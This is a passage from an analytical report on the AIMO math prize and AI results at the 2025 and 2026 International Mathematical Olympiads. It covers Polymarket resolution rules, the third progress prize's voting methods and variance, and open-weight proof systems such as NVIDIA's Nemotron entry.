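The largest of these markets was on Polymarket, where people bet real money. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a page that tracks the market's trades, shows 929 traders and a volume of $1 million. Under the first sentence of the rules, the market would resolve to "yes" if any AI "gets a gold medal in the International Math ..." by the end of the year. The rules then based the decision on whether the website of either the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize showed that an AI had won "the challenge/prize". The July scores might have met the first condition, but they did not meet the second. "Yes" was worth a tenth of a cent in the last trades Struct lists.

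Polymarket reused the same wording for *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, which runs until 31 December 2026. "Yes" shares cost about 82 cents that June, according to Struct. After the 2026 IMO, the price implied a chance of between 15 and 22 per cent, even though AI systems had by then achieved perfect scores on that year's problems. Some buyers had probably expected a gold-level score to be enough and changed their minds when the market did not pay. With only about $10,000 of trading, a few people could move the price, so it is weak evidence about the prize.

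## The third progress prize and open models at gold level, 2025 to 2026

The third progress prize raised the difficulty of the problems to IMO level but still marked only final answers. An answer could now be any whole number from 0 to 99,999, which cut the chance of a blind guess being correct from one in a thousand to one in 100,000. Each program had one H100 GPU and five hours for 50 problems. That is six minutes per problem, compared with an average of 90 minutes for IMO contestants. By 1 December 2025, according to Deleted User 968128, the leaderboard already showed a score of 38, four points above the previous winner's final score.

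More than 4,000 teams took part, according to *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (NII, 2026), an event notice from Japan's National Institute of Informatics. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), by a contestant, gives 46 as the top leaderboard score but doesn't specify whether the leaderboard was public or private. Kosuke Nakago, whose team at the Japanese company Sakana AI competed, said in a talk after the contest closed, *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026), that nobody reached 47. The winner therefore scored at most 46, and the $1,589,248 reserved for a score of 47 went unclaimed. First place was worth about $270,000.

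These facts are hard to reconcile with NII's statement that the year's contest "awarded over $2.5M in prizes". Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, a page about a related contest, lists the prizes at $2.2 million. Subtracting the unclaimed reserve leaves only about $600,000. NII's figure is probably the total on offer, including side prizes, rather than the amount the organisers paid.

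### Right answers that lost the vote

Nitarach used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, without further training. The model has 117 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion of them for each token. It filled roughly 75 of the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory, leaving enough to run eight solutions to a problem at once. Each solution could write and run Python. The program stopped early if four solutions reached the same answer. Otherwise, it took a vote that gave more weight to solutions in which the model had predicted the words with more confidence.

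Over 21 runs, this program averaged 39.3 out of 50, with scores from 34 to 42. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 with the same eight votes. Giving it 32 votes lowered its score to 26 because each solution then had less computing time.

Nitarach tried to improve the vote by making the solutions less alike, since extra votes add little if solutions tend to contain the same mistakes. If the errors of any two solutions have an average correlation of ρ, *N* votes are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so eight votes are equivalent to only about 2.6 when ρ is 0.3. He therefore told the model to start with small cases in some of the eight solutions, work backwards in others and classify the problem first in others. These mixtures scored between 38 and 40, about the same as before. A prompt that told the model to write code first scored 41, then 38 and 34 in repeat tests.

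His explanation is that the errors were already uncorrelated. He estimated their correlation, ρ, in 19 cases and got a negative number every time, but his formula gives a negative number whatever the model does. If *v* of *N* solutions are right and *p* is the chance that a solution is right, the formula takes the share of pairs in which both solutions are right, *v*(*v* − 1)/(*N*(*N* − 1)), subtracts *p*², and divides by *p*(1 − *p*). Because he calculated *p* from the same votes, as *v*/*N*, the formula reduces to −1/(*N* − 1). That is −0.143 for eight votes and −0.5 for three, which are the values he reports. The errors may well have been correlated, but his scores still show that none of his changes to the prompt reliably helped.

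A better way of choosing among the answers might have helped more. The contest's hosts found that gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 of the 50 private problems at least once in 20 attempts (pass@20, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 43 to 48) and about 49 in 100 attempts (pass@100). Nitarach uses "selection loss" for the points a system loses when it samples a right answer but does not choose it. He puts this loss at six points, measured from his best run of 42, but the gap between 42 and 45.5 is only 3.5, and it is about six only when measured from his average of 39.3. Part of that larger gap is not selection loss, because he sampled eight solutions rather than 20, and sometimes none of the eight would have been right.

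Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, with its other answers scattered. The chance that at least one of 20 samples is right is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9 per cent. But the right answer gets more votes than the common wrong answer only about 25 per cent of the time. This falls to about 10 per cent with 100 samples and close to zero with 1,000, because more samples make the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, which here is wrong. A single sample, with its 30 per cent chance of being right, would do better than any of these votes.

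Nakago describes such problems as easy to guess and hard to verify. A proposed answer to an olympiad problem usually can't be checked directly, whereas the proposed factors of a large number can be checked by multiplying them. He prefers methods in which the model compares several solutions, such as NVIDIA's GenSelect, to methods that judge each one separately. One entrant used recursive self-aggregation, in which the model reads a group of its earlier solutions, writes an improved one, and repeats the process. Another let several copies of the model share the results of their code as they worked.

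### Why erratic programs did well

Scores varied widely between runs of the same program, and the final ranking differed sharply from the one during the contest. Nakago blames time management. Kaggle presented the problems one at a time in random order, so a program had to decide how long to spend on each without knowing which problems remained. Scores also varied widely for the best-scoring program that a contestant had published, whose title included the score 44 out of 50.

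This favoured teams that took risks, because only the very top scores won money. If scores followed a normal distribution, a program with Nitarach's average of 39.3 and standard deviation of 1.7 would reach 45 about once in 2,500 runs. A more erratic program, with an average of 38 and a standard deviation of 3.5, would reach it about once in 44. In Nakago's example, if 200 teams submit a high-variance program, about four of them will reach 45, while a steadier program with a higher average has almost no chance. A high-variance program might answer easy problems quickly, spend most of its time on those of medium difficulty, and give the hardest ones only a few samples in the hope of a lucky correct answer.

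The winning score is therefore a poor estimate of how well the winning program would do on another 50 problems. The average of many runs is more informative, and gpt-oss-120b's average of 39.3 without extra training is impressive. Nakago suggests that the next contest show all the problems at the start, which would remove much of the luck in timing. He also suggests letting teams submit several answers with a confidence for each, though he concedes that this would be harder to understand and might help teams extract information about the hidden answers.

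His team did train gpt-oss-120b further. It found models of about 20 billion parameters easy to improve, but models above 100 billion very difficult to improve with published mathematical datasets. The team released its trained model and data.

A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The Fields Model Initiative based its interpretability contest on this, using models that teams had submitted to the third progress prize. Entrants had to work out whether a model solved a given problem robustly or relied on a spurious pattern, which the organisers had identified by testing altered versions of the problem. Submissions closed on 25 October 2026, with a workshop planned for 11 December.

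### Open models that write proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. It was the first open-weight model to reach gold level on IMO problems, which it did on those from the 2025 contest. OpenAI had not yet released its gold-level system, and only selected testers could use Google's. DeepSeek trained a generator to write proofs, a verifier to look for errors in them, and a meta-verifier to judge whether the verifier's criticisms were sound. This lets a system choose among proofs without a vote.

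NVIDIA used a similar loop of writing, checking and revising with a much smaller open-weight model, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that the model solved the first five problems of IMO 2025. A human expert reviewed the proofs and found that some contained unnecessary steps and leftover traces of the model's working.

In the hosts' tests on the third progress prize problems, the same model did worse than gpt-oss-120b at 1, 3, 5, 20 and 100 samples, on both the public and the private set. Nitarach concludes that ability on one set of problems does not transfer to another. But the two tests also differed in method. On the IMO problems, the model could criticise and rewrite its proofs over many rounds, while the hosts counted how often separate attempts gave the correct numerical answer. A small model may depend more on revision,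 so the difference in method could also have contributed to the result.

The IMO of July 2026 was a stronger test. NVIDIA, whose employees had won the second progress prize, entered a system built on Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 550 billion parameters. Official IMO graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than the gold cut-off. It solved four problems completely and earned one point each on the third and sixth. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system worked.

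The team used three versions of the model: the publicly released one, one fine-tuned on written proofs and critiques, and one trained with reinforcement learning. For each problem, each version wrote 16 proofs from each of eight prompts, making 384 in all. The two specially trained versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. If no proof passed, the models revised the 16 best ones using the judges' criticisms, and the cycle could run for up to eight rounds. At the end, all three versions graded the finalists from 0 to 7, giving each proof 48 grades in total, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average.

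Moshkov and colleagues tested the judges on 300 proofs, using a jury of three closed models from other companies as the standard. Requiring unanimous full marks rejected 81 per cent of the proofs that the jury marked correct, but accepted only 1 per cent of the others. Lowering the requirement to 14 of 16 full marks would have raised the latter figure to 17 per cent. The stricter rule suits a search because a rejected proof can still be revised, while a wrongly accepted one ends work on that problem.

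Even so, the judges could all make the same mistake. During the contest they gave the system's proofs about 32 points in total, and the outside jury later gave nearly the same score. The official score was 30, and the whole difference came from problems 3 and 6. Selection loss therefore has a counterpart in proofs, where a system can pick an argument that every model in the panel accepts but a human marker rejects.

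The run also used far more computing power than Kaggle allowed, about 4,800 GPU-hours for six problems on chips newer than the H100. The third progress prize gave each program five hours for 50 problems, so NVIDIA's system had about 8,000 times as much GPU time per problem. All six proofs it submitted were ready within 100 minutes of the start of their sessions, and further work within the time limit brought no improvement.

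### Other results from the 2026 Olympiad

RedNote, a Chinese social media company also known as Xiaohongshu, did better still. Its model dots-note-3.0 scored a perfect 42, according to Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). The company sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for marking and said the rules forbade human intervention during the test, according to *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the papers, and had to answer by a deadline. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system, Celia. Seven of the 666 students scored 42.

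RedNote promised in July to open-source dots-note-3.0 "in the near future". Several people ran their own tests of models whose weights were already public. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported 42 points for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a test by the coding tool maker Cline, reported 35 points for Kimi K3.

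| Model | Score on IMO 2026 | Who marked it | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, three versions | 30 | official IMO graders | public |
| dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to RedNote | promised in July |
| Kimi K3 | 42 | Das's own test | public |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | AI models, for Cline | public |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | AI models, for Cline | public |

Cline's headline result, a gold medal for 12 cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash, is the weakest in the table. Cline's testers ran each model several times and kept the best score on each problem, so the total may combine different attempts, but the price covers only one run. DeepSeek V4 Flash got full marks on three problems and its other nine points as partial credit from AI graders. NVIDIA's experience suggests that such graders can be too generous by a couple of points, and losing two would have put the model below the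 gold cut-off, though Kimi K3 had a larger margin.

Open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones in harder mathematics after reaching gold level at the Olympiad. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Expert reviewers found major errors in every submission from the system built on the open-weight Kimi K3. The best system, which used a closed OpenAI model, solved nine of the problems.

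### The proof contest and the grand prize

NVIDIA's entry came closer to the grand prize than any of the closed systems of 2025 had. It reached gold under official marking and worked in ordinary mathematical prose, with no formal prover, other tools or internet access. Moshkov and colleagues also published the parameters of both trained versions, the data they used for that training, their code and the submitted proofs. This meets most of XTX's requirements for winners of the first progress prize, unless "data" also covers everything that went into the original model. But the grand prize must be won in an AIMO-approved competition, and the IMO's assessment was not one. DeepSeekMath-V2, the smaller Nemotron model and dots-note-3.0 fail the same condition, regardless of what RedNote publishes about dots-note-3.0.

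In June 2026 the prize's organisers launched a contest with a more suitable format, in which experts would grade proofs for six IMO-style problems. The progress prizes had not tested proof writing. Entrants could use only base models from three fully open families: OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle; SmolLM, from Hugging Face; and Apertus, from a group of Swiss institutions. This rule avoided any dispute over training data, but it excluded gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K3 and the DeepSeek and Nemotron models, and with them every open model that had reached gold level.

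This contest may be the source of the ProofPilot Prize. NII's notice for an event on 21 July lists Yi-Chia Chen of Waseda University as the winner of that prize and the MathCorpus Prize. The prize's name and the event's date fit a trial of proof grading that began in June, though neither NII nor the AIMO Prize's announcement makes the connection. NII gives no score for Chen's entry.

The announcement did not present the contest as a route to the grand prize, and winning ProofPilot evidently did not mean winning the grand prize. NII's total for the year, even if it includes uncollected money, is only about half of the $5 million grand prize. As of early December 2026, XTX Markets had announced no grand prize winner.
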